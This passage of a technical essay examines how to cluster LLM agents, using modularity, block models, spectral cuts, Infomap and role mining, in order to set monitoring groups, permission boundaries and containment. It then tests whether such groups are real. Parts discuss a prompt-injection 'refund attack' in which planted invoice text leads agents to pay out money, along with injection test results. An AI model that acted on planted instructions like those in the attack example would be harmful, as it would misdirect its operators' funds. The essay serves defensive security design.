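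The running example is affected much sooner. Without O, finance and support each have a total degree of 7, and 7 × 7 = 49 is well above 2 × 7 × 1 = 14, so they stay separate. If the company adds six more three-agent teams, each fully linked inside and unconnected to the rest, the graph has 25 links. The right-hand side of the rule becomes 2 × 25 × 1 = 50, so merging finance with support now raises *Q*, even though neither team has changed. If the S3–F2 link is missing from the log, the two are separate again. McDiarmid and Skerman also point out this sensitivity to a single link, which could be a mistake in the data.

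*Community detection in graphs* (2009), a general review, notes that real networks usually contain groups of very different sizes, so clustering may miss many of the small ones. This is a problem for security because even two agents may need their own boundary if they have permission to move money.

Raising the resolution setting, γ, is a partial fix. γ multiplies the chance term, and therefore the left-hand side of the merge rule. With γ = 2, finance and support stay separate in the 25-link system, because 98 is more than 50. But the formula doesn't determine which value to use. *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.5, 1, 4 and 32 as common choices, and a value high enough to keep small teams separate may break up large ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy advise looking inside each group for smaller ones.

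A more thorough fix is to replace *Q* with the Constant Potts Model, which Leiden can also maximise. For a group with *e* internal links and *n* nodes, its score is *e* − γ*n*(*n* − 1)/2, so γ sets a density threshold. Merging two groups raises the score only if the links between them exceed γ times the number of pairs between them, regardless of the rest of the graph. Finance and support have one link across nine pairs, so they stay apart at any γ above about 0.11. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) recounts a proof that this model has no resolution limit under one formal definition, but argues that the definition doesn't cover the whole problem.

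The Constant Potts Model does not solve the hub problem. With O's links at a weight of 5 and O in finance, the weight between the groups is 16 across 12 pairs, so keeping them apart requires a γ of at least 1.33. Support has an internal density of 1, so it splits up at that setting. No value of γ recovers both teams, and the operator still has to remove O before clustering.

### Stochastic block models

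A stochastic block model assumes that each node in a graph belongs to a group and that the chance of a link forming between two nodes depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means finding the groups and link probabilities that make the observed links most likely. These probabilities can take any values, so the members of a group may have many links to one another or none at all.

This lets the model describe an orchestrator. O links to every agent, so if it has a group of its own, the chance of a link is 1 inside each team, 1 between O and either team, and 1/9 between finance and support. The observed graph then has a probability of 0.043. If O is in finance instead, there are only two groups, the chance of a link between them is 4/12, and the probability falls to about 0.0005, some 90 times lower. Part of the difference arises because a third group always gives the model more freedom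 to fit the graph, so a fair comparison has to penalise extra groups.

The basic model also handles hubs poorly. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, showed that ignoring differences in degree can badly distort the groups. According to *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020), the basic model often finds only a busy core and a quiet periphery. If a company had five teams, each with its own orchestrator, the model might group the five orchestrators together. That group would be poor for monitoring a refund from start to finish but perhaps good for permissions, since the orchestrators do the same kind of work. Karrer and Newman's degree-corrected version adds a setting for how active each node is, which makes it better at finding the teams. It far outperformed the basic version on both real and artificial networks.

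Directed versions can set the chance that support contacts finance separately from the chance that finance contacts support, which is useful when links represent authority. But the standard models assume that links arise independently once the groups are known. One refund can trigger messages from S1 to S3, S3 to F2 and F2 to F3, so a model that treats those three links as independent evidence will overstate the certainty of its grouping.

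### Cuts and spectral methods

An operator who only wants few links to cross the boundary can look for a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of links whose removal splits the graph in two. Without O, this is the S3–F2 link. With O linked once to everyone, separating the teams requires removing four links, but separating F1 from everything else requires removing only three. The minimum cut therefore isolates one agent, which could equally be F1, F3, S1 or S2.

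Dividing the number of links cut by the total degree of the smaller side corrects for this. Separating F1 alone then scores 3/3 = 1, and the division into teams scores 4/10 = 0.4, where lower is better. Cuts suit containment because the operator must block or guard each link across the boundary, and the links can have directions and weights that reflect permissions. When an alert occurs, the operator can also compute a cut between a suspect agent and whatever needs protection.

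Spectral methods look for a similar boundary with linear algebra. They give each node a number, so that linked nodes tend to have similar numbers, and divide the graph where the numbers change sign or leave a gap. In the simplest version, the numbers come from an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each link. For the six agents without O, they are:

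| F1 | F2 | F3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |

The signs give the two teams, and the values closer to zero mark the agents on the boundary. The same matrix describes how heat flows in Simon's building. Its eigenvalue here, 0.438 per hour, is the rate at which the temperature difference between the teams fades when the link between them is as strong as the others. This rate gives the half-life of 95 minutes found earlier.

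Adding O leaves the six numbers unchanged and gives O a value of 0, so O belongs to neither team. This holds even when O's links weigh 5, where modularity found no division. At that weight, however, the eigenvalue rises to 5.438, and the difference between the teams halves in under eight minutes, while the slowest differences inside a team halve in about five minutes. The method still finds the teams, but they are hardly independent any more, so the division might help an operator assign monitors but would be little help with containment.

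The result depends on O treating both teams equally. A spectral method will split any graph into as many parts as the operator requests, whether or not the graph has real groups.

### Following a random walker

Infomap groups nodes based on flow through the graph. *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and alpha discovery* (2026) uses Louvain to group companies and describes Infomap as a substitute that optimises the description length of random walks.

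Suppose a walker follows a random link at each step, and an observer must report its position in as few bits as possible. The observer can give the nodes in each group short names and reuse those names in other groups, just as many towns have a Station Road, but must then send an extra signal whenever the walker changes groups. If the groups are good, the walker stays inside each one for a long time, so the observer seldom sends that signal.

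Without O, describing the walk takes 2.32 bits per step with two teams and 2.56 with one undivided group. With O linked once to every agent, it takes 3.12 bits with two teams and 2.76 with one group, because the walker moves between teams through the hub so often that separate names no longer shorten the description. In this small example, Infomap stops detecting the teams sooner than modularity does.

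Infomap can follow the direction of links, although its random walker has to restart elsewhere when it reaches a dead end, such as a payment tool. It seems best suited to monitoring, because it groups agents that tend to pass ordinary work among themselves. Faults and attacks may spread differently, since one agent can send a false statement to all its neighbours at once, and an attacker will choose a useful link over a busy one.

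### Letting a node belong to several groups

All the methods so far, at least in their basic forms, put each node in exactly one group. This is a poor fit for an orchestrator that works for both teams. Overlapping methods allow a node to belong to more than one group.

One approach builds groups from cliques, which are sets of nodes that all link to one another. It chains together cliques of a chosen size if they share all but one of their nodes. At size four, the example has two cliques, finance with O and support with O. They share only O, so they remain separate groups that both include O. At size three, the clique of F2, S3 and O connects finance to support, and everything becomes one group. The result again depends on a setting the operator has to choose, in this case the clique size.

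Overlap suits monitoring, since both groups' monitors should see what O does. It is riskier for permissions. If O received both groups' permissions, it would hold more authority than any other agent, and an attacker who deceived it could use all of that authority. For containment, a shared agent is a path between the groups, so an operator who isolates the support group still has to decide what happens to O.

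### Grouping by similar neighbours

Two agents can do the same job without ever exchanging a message. If ten copies of an invoice reader each take work from O and write to the same database, they have identical neighbours but no links to each other. A method that compares neighbours would put all ten together, but modularity gives no reason to do so.

A looser version compares positions in the graph and doesn't require shared neighbours. *Role Discovery in Networks* (Rossi and Ahmed, 2014) defines roles as patterns of connection, such as the centre of a star or a node at its edge. Two orchestrators in different departments could then share a role even if they had no contacts in common.

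Network engineers have used these ideas for years to decide which machines may communicate. In 2003, Tan, Poletto and colleagues grouped computers into roles to simplify policy checks and network segmentation (*Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns*). *SPGNN-API* (2023) divides servers and cloud resources into segments, explicitly assuming that members of a segment communicate in similar ways. It uses a directed graph with each link labelled by the service in use.

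The running example shows why such labels matter. With O included, F1's neighbours are F2, F3 and O, while F3's are F1, F2 and O. F1 and F3 share two of their three neighbours, so a method that merged nodes above a similarity of 0.6 would put them together. That would be a dangerous permission group, because F1 reads invoices from outside and F3 approves payments. F2 would join neither of them, and by this measure it is as similar to S1 as it is to F1. The graph needs to include at least the tools each agent uses, so that reading an inbox and approving a payment count as different kinds of link.

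Methods that group agents by their position in the network can also produce one very large group. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) clustered 90,704 Moltbook agents using five network features, such as how many replies they sent and received. One cluster of peripheral agents held 93.5% of them, which partly inflated the clustering's quality score. The study ruled out one common algorithm because its memory use grows with the square of the number of agents.

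### NetSlicer, a precedent from data centres

The closest tested precedent for the operator's problem comes from data centres, where administrators often don't know which machines belong to which application. In *NetSlicer*, Schiff, Ziv and colleagues (2018) tried to work out these groupings from network traffic alone, partly so that security teams could write rules about which machines may connect. Two of the researchers worked at GuardiCore Labs, part of a company that sells this kind of network segmentation.

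They collected data from three data centres, one running mostly Linux and two mostly Windows. They monitored only 143 to 174 machines in each, although those machines communicated with thousands of others. For every connection, they recorded which machine started it, which received it, and the port number, which usually indicates the service. They did not record how often two machines communicated or how much data they exchanged. They also worked with an analyst to identify the real applications by hand, between 40 and 85 per data centre, so that they could compare the results with them.

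A typical application has three tiers: a load balancer that receives requests, servers that process them, and databases. The servers in the middle tier may never contact one another, but they share neighbours because each takes requests from the load balancer and queries the databases. *NetSlicer* therefore first merges machines with similar neighbours into tiers, then merges tiers with strong connections between them into applications.

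The similarity calculation has to discount hubs. In a Windows data centre, almost every machine contacts the domain controller, which handles logins, so sharing it as a neighbour is weak evidence that two machines are alike. *NetSlicer* gives each service a weight of *s* to the power α, where *s* is the similarity between the two least similar machines that use the service and α is between 2 and 6. If α is 2, a database used only by near-identical servers, with *s* = 0.9, gets a weight of 0.81, while a domain controller whose least similar users have *s* = 0.2 gets 0.04. Since the similarities and weights depend on each other, the algorithm recalculates both, merges machines whose similarity exceeds 0.6, and repeats until no more merge. A separate filter stops hubs from pulling many tiers into one application.

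Schiff and colleagues scored each method by how well its groups agreed with the analyst's, after correcting for chance agreement. *NetSlicer* did best in two of the data centres. In the third, a hybrid did better. It used *NetSlicer* to find the tiers, and combined them into applications using node2vec, a general method that turns each node's surroundings into a list of numbers. Louvain on its own did worst. Schiff and colleagues concluded that applications in data centres do not behave like the communities that modularity is designed to find.

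They also scored the methods on pairs of machines that communicate, because a firewall rule applies to a connection. Node2vec on its own labelled machines fairly well but scored very poorly on connections, perhaps because it misplaced the machines with the most links. The connection score would also matter to an operator of agents, because misplacing one orchestrator puts many links on the wrong side of a boundary.

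Most methods did worse in the two Windows data centres, where the traffic is noisier and almost half the machines each made up a whole application. Clustering algorithms usually look for groups of more than one, so they tend to group such machines with others. Analysts who saw *NetSlicer*'s output said that checking and correcting it would take them much less time than labelling everything by hand. This supports using the output as a first draft, but doesn't show that it can set the rules without review.

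The evidence on stochastic block models is thin. Schiff and colleagues mention early signs that generic versions did poorly, but they report no scores and leave a proper comparison to future work. In *Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation* (2025), Mani, Hsieh and colleagues later combined communication patterns with domain knowledge to infer the roles of machines in public clouds. They report significantly higher accuracy than existing algorithms in a real deployment.

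For agents, a tool's name could replace the port number. The comparison is weaker for messages between agents. A database port accepts a limited range of requests, but a message to F2 can contain a question, a sales figure or an instruction to pay $4,800, and all three would look like the same kind of link.

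## Testing whether the groups are real

A clustering algorithm returns groups for almost any graph, even a random one. Before attaching monitors and permissions to those groups, an operator needs evidence that the groups reflect a lasting pattern in how the agents interact, rather than an accident of one log or one run of the algorithm.

Four tests can supply some evidence that the groups are real: comparing the clustering's score with the scores of randomised graphs, rerunning the clustering with other seeds, settings and methods, looking for very different divisions that score almost as well, and predicting interactions left out of the data. Each can expose a different kind of spurious group, but none can prove that a boundary stops influence, because all four rely on recorded traffic.

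### Comparing with randomised graphs

A random graph usually has a modularity score well above 0, even though modularity subtracts the share of links expected inside groups by chance. That correction works for a division chosen in advance, but the algorithm searches through many divisions and keeps the best. Every random graph has some patches that happen to be dense, and the search finds them. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) made this point in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, and argued that any judgement of a score's significance has to account for it.

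McDiarmid and Skerman describe how the best score depends on the mean degree (the average number of links per node) in large graphs where every pair has the same chance of a link:

- If the mean degree is at most about 1, the best *Q* approaches 1, because the graph falls apart into many small pieces.
- If the mean degree is above 1 but stays bounded as the graph grows, *Q* settles at neither 0 nor 1.
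- If the mean degree keeps growing, *Q* falls towards 0, and is almost certainly below 3.06 divided by the square root of the mean degree.

With 100 links per node, that ceiling is 0.31, so a higher score would be evidence against this kind of randomness. With nine links per node the ceiling is 1.02, which rules out nothing, since *Q* is always below 1. For sparse graphs, the operator has to generate random graphs and score them:

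1. Pick two links, say F1–F2 and S1–S2, and exchange their ends to get F1–S2 and S1–F2. Skip the exchange if it would duplicate a link or join an agent to itself.
2. Repeat until the original wiring is gone. Every agent still has the same number of links.
3. Run the same clustering algorithm with the same settings, and record its best score.
4. Do this for a thousand graphs, and find the share that score at least as high as the real one.

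McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing the real division with random divisions of the same graph is likely to give a false positive, because random divisions into a fixed number of groups have an average *Q* below 0 on every graph. In the six-agent example without O, putting each agent in one of two groups by a coin flip gives an average of −0.087, so the real division's score of 0.357 looks high by comparison.

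The result looks weaker when the real graph is properly compared with graphs that give each agent the same number of links. There are only 54 of these, counting the real one, with three links each for F2 and S3 and two for each of the other four agents. Six of them, including the real one, consist of two triangles joined by a link, and all six score 0.357. Half of the other 48 have a best score of 0.204, and half have 0.122. The average over all 54 is 0.185. One graph in nine therefore scores as high as the real one, so the example fails the usual 5% significance test. Any other wiring with the same number of links per agent would also fail, because none scores higher.

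The randomised graphs also have to keep any structure that the operator's choices built into the real one. If the operator used projection, for example, ten agents that share one currency converter are all linked to each other. Exchanging the ends of those links breaks up the block, so the real graph scores better than its randomised versions even if the agents share nothing else. The operator should instead shuffle the record of which agent used which tool, then project the shuffled record.

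### Measuring how far two divisions agree

The next test compares divisions with one another, which requires a score for how closely they agree. When O is linked to all six agents, two divisions tie for the highest *Q*, and they differ only in where they put O.

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs. Seven nodes form 21 pairs, and each division puts nine of them in the same group. Six pairs are together in both divisions. If someone shuffled the agents among groups of the same sizes, 9 × 9/21 = 3.86 pairs would be together in both on average. The index is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

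(6 − 3.86)/(9 − 3.86) = 0.42.

Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Adjusted mutual information applies the same correction to how much knowing an agent's group in one division reduces uncertainty about its group in the other, and here it equals 0.45. Both scores are low given that the divisions disagree about only one of the seven agents, but that agent is the orchestrator, so the disagreement matters.

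Normalised mutual information, an older score, does not correct for chance, so it favours divisions with many small groups. If O were left out and each of the other six agents had its own group, this score would put the agreement with the two teams at 0.56, while both adjusted scores would give 0.

### Changing the seed, the setting and the method

To test stability, the operator can run the algorithm a hundred times with different random seeds and record how often each pair of agents shares a group. If each run found one of the two best divisions, F1 and F2 would always be together, but O would join them only in some runs. The pair counts are more useful than an average agreement score because they show which agent's place is uncertain.

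The operator should also vary the resolution setting, γ. Without O, the two teams are the best division for every γ from 0.29 to 2.33, a wide range that includes the default of 1. With O, the members of each team stay together for γ from 0.65 to 2.17, but O gets its own group once γ passes 1.30. A grouping that appeared only between 0.98 and 1.03 would deserve much less trust.

These checks can expose groups that depend on chance or on one setting, but not an error that the method makes every time. For example, once the company has eight teams, the resolution limit causes a perfect search for the highest *Q* to merge finance with support, whatever the seed. Agreement between methods with different assumptions, such as Leiden and a stochastic block model, is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among a hundred runs of Leiden. Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret, because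 they may detect different kinds of group.

### Many different divisions with nearly the same score

Even when the algorithm works well, many other divisions may score almost as high as the best one. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010) found in *Performance of Modularity Maximization in Practical Contexts* that an exponential number of divisions typically have high *Q* scores, with no clear peak. Those divisions can differ substantially, for example in the sizes of their groups.

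The ring of 30 small groups from the previous section shows how many divisions can have nearly the same score. Merging two neighbouring groups raises *Q* by 0.0008, and the operator can make up to 15 such mergers without using any group twice. There are 1,860,498 ways to choose which neighbours to merge, including merging none, and the resulting divisions all score within about 0.012 of one another. Two of them tie for the highest score, because there are two ways to pair up all the groups around the ring. The adjusted Rand index between these two divisions is only 0.41. An operator who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

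A steady *Q* over time is poor evidence that the groups are steady. McDiarmid and Skerman show that if a fraction *x* of the links disappears, the best *Q* changes by less than 2*x*. A logging fault that loses 1% of the links therefore changes the best *Q* by less than 0.02, but it may change the best division a great deal.

The remedy is to collect all the divisions that score within a small margin of the best and find what they have in common. In the ring, each original group of five stays together in all 1.86 million of these divisions. The operator could rely on those groups and treat any larger grouping as a choice the data do not determine.

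### Predicting interactions left out of the data

If groups capture something lasting, they should help predict interactions that the algorithm did not use. To test this, the operator hides some links, finds groups in the rest, and estimates how likely a link is within and between those groups. The hidden links should get higher probabilities than pairs of agents with no link in the full data.

In the six-agent example, we can hide each of the seven links in turn. Whichever link we hide, the best division based on the other six is still the two teams. When the hidden link is inside a team, every other pair inside the teams has a link, while only one of the nine pairs across them does. The hidden pair therefore ranks above all eight pairs that have no link, so the groups predict all six links inside the teams perfectly. When the hidden link is S3–F2, which the refund attack uses, no links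 remain between the teams. The hidden pair then ties with the eight unlinked pairs, so the groups don't help predict it.

On a larger system, the groups should also beat a forecast based only on how active each agent is. Otherwise they may score well just by identifying busy agents. The operator should also hide whole tasks instead of single messages, because one refund produces a chain of messages, and a missing step is easy to guess when most of the chain is visible. It is better still to find the groups in March's logs and use them to predict April's interactions, which is closer to how the operator intends to use the groups.

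This test can reject groups that fit only the noise in one log. But real groups may also fail it if the log contains too few links to find them.

### Groups that exist but cannot be found

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Inference and Phase Transitions in the Detection of Modules in Networks*, worked out where that happens. They assumed a large, sparse graph generated by a stochastic block model with *k* groups of equal size and a mean degree of *c*. Let *c*_in be the number of nodes times the chance of a link between two nodes in the same group, and let *c*_out be the same product for nodes in different groups. Recovering the groups better than by guessing requires

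|*c*_in − *c*_out| > *k*√*c*.

With two groups, an agent has on average *c*_in/2 links inside its group and *c*_out/2 links across the boundary, for a total of *c*. If *c* is 3, then *c*_in + *c*_out = 6. The difference has to exceed 2√3 ≈ 3.46, so *c*_out has to be below 1.27. This means that, on average, at most about 0.63 of an agent's three links, or 21%, can cross the boundary.

If the two groups had no effect on who contacts whom, 1.5 of the three links would cross. When between 0.63 and 1.5 links cross, the groups do affect the traffic, but the graph doesn't contain enough information to reveal them. Mathematicians later proved this for two groups. In this range, a clustering algorithm will still return a division, perhaps with a high *Q*, but the division will be no better than a guess.

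Groups are easier to detect when agents have more links. With two groups and an average of *c* links per agent, the groups are detectable only if the share of links that cross between them is below (1 − 1/√*c*)/2. This limit rises from 21% at three links per agent to 36% at twelve and 45% at a hundred. An operator can raise *c* by observing for longer, as long as the new links are independent evidence and not repeats from the same few agents.

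### Why a small system needs a different test

The threshold describes graphs whose number of nodes tends to infinity. A graph of six agents has no sharp limit, and even a perfectly clear division may not reach statistical significance, as the 54 rewired graphs showed.

An operator who knows the teams in advance can skip the search for groups and check how often randomly assigned team labels fit the graph as well as the real ones. This helps little when there are very few agents. Six agents can be split into two teams of three in only ten ways, so random labels will fit as well as the real ones at least one time in ten. Nine agents can be split into three teams of three in 280 ways, which is enough for a meaningful test.

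Running the system many times in a test environment, with different labels or roles for the agents each time, would help the operator see whether traffic follows these assignments or stays with particular agents. Observing the same agents in the same jobs again doesn't show whether the group is real, because any accident in how they are connected will repeat too.

A small system also lets the operator check every possible division. Six agents can be divided in 203 ways and seven in 877, so a computer can score them all without using a random seed. It can also test whether the result changes if the log wrongly includes or omits any one link. In the example without O, the two teams remain the single best division after deleting any one of the seven links or adding any one of the eight missing ones. This is better evidence than a significance test with 54 outcomes. The operator can also run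 an experiment by putting a harmless marked phrase in a test email to S1 and checking which agents repeat it.

### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

*The Ground Truth about Metadata and Community Detection in Networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2017) argues that no list operators already trust, such as the company's list of teams, is the ground truth for the groups. If the groups don't match the list, the algorithm may have done badly, but the list may also be irrelevant to who interacts with whom, or it may describe a different aspect of the system from the one the algorithm detected. The graph may also have no groups.

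They also prove that the graph alone cannot show which groups produced it, because different groups, combined with different processes for creating links, can produce the same graph. A second theorem shows that no algorithm for finding groups is best on all graphs, because they all do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

The six agents in the running example have at least two accurate labellings. The first divides them by team, into finance and support. The second divides them by risk: F1 and S1 read outside material, F2, F3 and S3 handle outgoing money, and S2 only searches. The groups that the Leiden algorithm would find in the agents' graph have an adjusted Rand index of 1 with the first labelling and −0.18 with the second, which is worse than chance. An operator who wanted to limit which agents can handle outgoing money might still prefer the second.

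The second theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because operators don't deal with every possible graph. Schiff and colleagues could reasonably reject Louvain for their data centres because the analyst's labels matched a purpose. Operators of agents also need labels that match a purpose, chosen separately for monitoring, permissions and containment.

### How three studies tested their groups

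Few studies of comparable networks report a full set of these tests. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers a large library of computer-checked mathematics. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for factions among language-model agents. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents gather food, reproduce and leave written notes.

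| | Li and colleagues | Del Giudice and colleagues | *TerraLingua* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7,563 source files | 9, 12 or 25 agents | all agents that lived during a run, starting with 20 |
| Links | one file imports another | one agent adopts another's vote | contact, messages, exchanges, parenthood |
| Method | Louvain | Louvain | SLPA, which allows overlap |
| Test against chance | none for the import graph | shuffled labels | none in the group analysis |
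| Stability of the clustering | proposed as a later check | not part of the procedure | not part of the procedure |

Groups can have a high *Q* without matching the units people use. People have already sorted Mathlib's files into directories, much as a company sorts agents into teams. Louvain found 16 groups of files with a *Q* of 0.64, but their agreement with the top-level directories was only 0.42 by normalised mutual information and 0.28 by the adjusted Rand index. In one group of 1,398 files, 893 came from the category theory directory. Another group combined 531 files on ring theory with 377 from the algebra directory and 253 on linear algebra, while hundreds more algebra files were in other groups.

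The score of 0.64 probably isn't just noise. An approximation by Guimerà and colleagues gives a best *Q* of about 0.46 for a plain random graph of this size. This is only a rough guide, because a plain random graph has no node as connected as Mathlib's most popular file, which 167 others import, and Mathlib's imports can't form a cycle. McDiarmid and Skerman's ceiling doesn't help here because the mean degree, 6.2, is too low. Li and colleagues name the Leiden algorithm and other resolution settings as possible robustness checks.

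They also analysed the individual theorems and definitions inside the files. Groups based on the dependencies between them had an agreement of 0.34 with the naming scheme, whereas the naming scheme and the file layout had an agreement of 0.71. The higher figure is unsurprising because people created both the names and the layout. For the same reason, an operator whose groups matched both the list of teams and the agents' names would have only one piece of evidence.

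Repeated experiments suit small systems. Del Giudice and colleagues ran one in which agents from three to five model families had to agree on a leader, or vote to remove one another until few enough remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. The researchers counted how often a recipient's next vote matched the one it had received, and used the Louvain algorithm to find groups in the resulting graph. They then compared these groups with the agents' model families using adjusted mutual information. They ran each configuration 50 times.

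When agents could not see which family the others belonged to, agreement between the groups they formed and their families was 0.02 to 0.08. When they could, it was 0.24 to 0.53 in the leadership game and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. When every agent in the removal game was given a false family label, agreement was 0.55 to 0.69 with the false labels but only 0.03 to 0.29 with the true families. Labelling agents with arbitrary colour names also produced factions.

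To check for chance, the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times within each run and compared how strongly agents favoured others with the same label before and after shuffling. They also tested whether the agreement score was above 0 across the runs, and reported factions only if all four statistical tests passed. All 24 experiments with true or false family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did.

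These tests show that the groups follow the labels, but they leave open whether the agents also form groups without labels. The low scores mean only that whatever groups Louvain found did not match the model families. Comparing *Q* with its values in randomised graphs would have addressed that question.

The result also complicates later testing. If an operator tells its agents which group they belong to, they may start to favour their own group, and later traffic will appear to confirm the division. Across the cooperative tasks, the labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

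*TerraLingua* allows groups to overlap, which a shared orchestrator would require. Its researchers weighted each kind of contact by hand, including 0.1 for an encounter, 0.5 for a message, 5 for exchanging a written note and 10 for being parent and child. They added up the weights over a whole run, then applied SLPA, an algorithm in which nodes repeatedly pass labels to their neighbours and can end up with several. In most conditions, almost no agent belonged to more than one group. The highest overlap was 5.3%, in the condition where writing a note used energy.

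The weights may have heavily influenced these groups, because one family tie counts as much as 100 encounters. Thefts count as much as gifts, so two agents that only robbed each other could end up in the same group. SLPA also makes random choices, so different seeds can produce different groups from the same graph. The study ran each condition with five seeds, but each seed produced a different simulated world, so the runs show how much the worlds vary rather than whether the groups within one world are stable.

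The best evidence that the groups are real is that, on average, 41% of the agents in a group read a note associated with that group, compared with 6% of agents outside it. But this evidence is not fully independent of how the groups were defined. To read a note, an agent has to be in the same place as the note or receive it from another agent, and being near other agents and exchanging notes both add to the links that define the groups. Agents also lived for at most 100 time steps, while runs in the main condition averaged about 1,671, so many agents outside the group had probably died before the note was written or were born after it was gone. A fairer comparison would include only agents that were alive and nearby at the time.

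## Turning groups into permissions

Agents that exchange many messages often should not share permissions. One agent usually contacts another because it needs something done that it can't do itself. For example, F2 sends its drafts to F3 because F2 isn't allowed to approve them. Grouping agents by traffic therefore tends to bring together agents with different permissions. If the operator then gives the whole group one permission set, F2 can approve its own drafts.

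Suppose each of the six agents needs one tool that no other agent needs. A grant is one agent's permission to use one tool.

| Rule | Grants | Unnecessary grants |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own tool | 6 | 0 |
| Each agent gets all its team's tools | 18 | 12 |
| Each agent gets every tool | 36 | 30 |

Team permissions halve the number of grants compared with full access, but two-thirds of the remaining grants are unnecessary. The unnecessary share grows with team size. If a team has *k* agents that each need a different tool, pooling their permissions creates *k*² grants, of which only *k* are necessary, so 90% are unnecessary in a team of ten.

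Some surplus grants are much more dangerous than others. Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or agent may carry out every step of a sensitive action, and it is the reason the company has both F2 and F3. With pooled permissions, F2 can approve its own drafts, and F1, which reads invoices from outside the company, can draft and approve a payment alone. Under the original division, text planted in an invoice would have to get past both F2 and F3 before any money moved. With pooled permissions, it would only have to mislead F1, and the other two agents might never see the payment.

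### Role mining

Companies have long faced the same problem with their employees. Many use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as invoice clerk, and assigns people to those roles. Role mining derives the roles from a table of the permissions each person already holds or uses, by searching for a small set of roles that reproduces the table.

This is a form of clustering, but it compares permissions instead of counting messages, so it avoids the main fault of team permissions. Like the methods that compare neighbours, it would put ten copies of F1 together. No two of the six agents in the example use the same tool, so it would produce six roles with one permission each.

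That result depends on a complete and accurate table. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a newly deployed agent has no history to mine. A history can also mislead, because it shows what an agent used, not what it needed. Suppose all six agents start with full access, and F2 once approves its own draft because F3 is slow to respond. Role mining may turn that logged lapse into a permanent permission. Conversely, if F2 makes only ten bank refunds a month, an algorithm that discards rare entries as noise could remove a permission the company needs.

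Another problem is that role mining scores a set of roles by how closely it reproduces the table, and that score doesn't indicate how much damage an attacker could do with those roles.

### Removing a tool to see what breaks

PRISM replaces the records with an experiment. Luo and colleagues define how necessary a tool is for a task as the chance of completing the task with the tool, minus the chance of completing it without. They can measure both in a sandbox, a simulated environment that they reset after every run. The procedure has five steps:

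1. Run each task with every tool available.
2. Reset the sandbox, remove some of the tools, and run the task again.
3. Train a model on the outcomes to predict which other combinations of tools would be enough. Testing them all is impossible, since 47 tools have about 141 trillion subsets.
4. Combine tasks with similar needs into roles, and stop adding roles when another one would bring little improvement.
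5. Adjust the tools in each role to limit what an attacker could reach, and offer an administrator several versions.

When a new task arrives, a separate program reads its description and chooses a role before the agent calls any tool.

One of the paper's cases involves an operations assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. Its task was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating a report. Removing the command terminal made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of runs with full access. Without the terminal, the assistant read a copy of the logs elsewhere. A method based on frequency of use had classed the terminal as necessary.

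Luo and colleagues compared PRISM with two role-mining algorithms on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. The last column gives the largest share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from any one tool in a role.

| | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | High-risk tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Basic role mining | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
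| Role mining that tolerates noise | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

Role mining did badly. It removed tools that tasks needed but rarely used, and it kept dangerous ones because agents used them often. Clustering the tasks was also worse than PRISM's method of forming roles. When the researchers used clustering instead in step 4, the number of roles rose to 13.1 and the share of high-risk tools within reach rose to 22.8%.

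Without step 5, PRISM completed almost as many tasks with the same number of roles, but an attacker could reach 27.3% of the high-risk tools instead of 15.9%. This is why an operator shouldn't judge permissions by counting them, as in the table of 6, 18 and 36 grants.

These figures come from simulations, where tools return a narrower range of results than they would in a real company, so a tool that seems unnecessary in the sandbox may matter in production. The predictions were also less reliable for the small tool sets that PRISM recommends. They were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% of the time when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained. Luo and colleagues tested only single agents, so the results are not direct evidence about teams in which one agent lacks a tool but another agent does the work that requires it.

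PRISM also can't remove a permission that the task requires. In 486 prompt-injection tests, an agent with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed permission to change something. The refund attack also depends on such permissions. Each agent uses only the tool its job needs, so the attack remains possible even under the smallest arrangement, which has six grants.

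### When no permission set is the smallest

To apply least privilege, an operator must be able to tell which of two permission sets is smaller. This is often difficult because cloud services group permissions into scopes, each covering a fixed list of operations. Suppose S2 has to search orders, and the shop's software offers one scope for reading and editing orders and another for reading orders, invoices and customer records without changing anything. Either scope is enough for the task, but each includes operations that the other lacks.

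*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. A permission set is sufficient if it covers every operation in a task, and minimal if no other sufficient set covers only some of the operations it covers. A task has a unique smallest set only if it has exactly one minimal set. Xu built tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, then listed every minimal set for each task.

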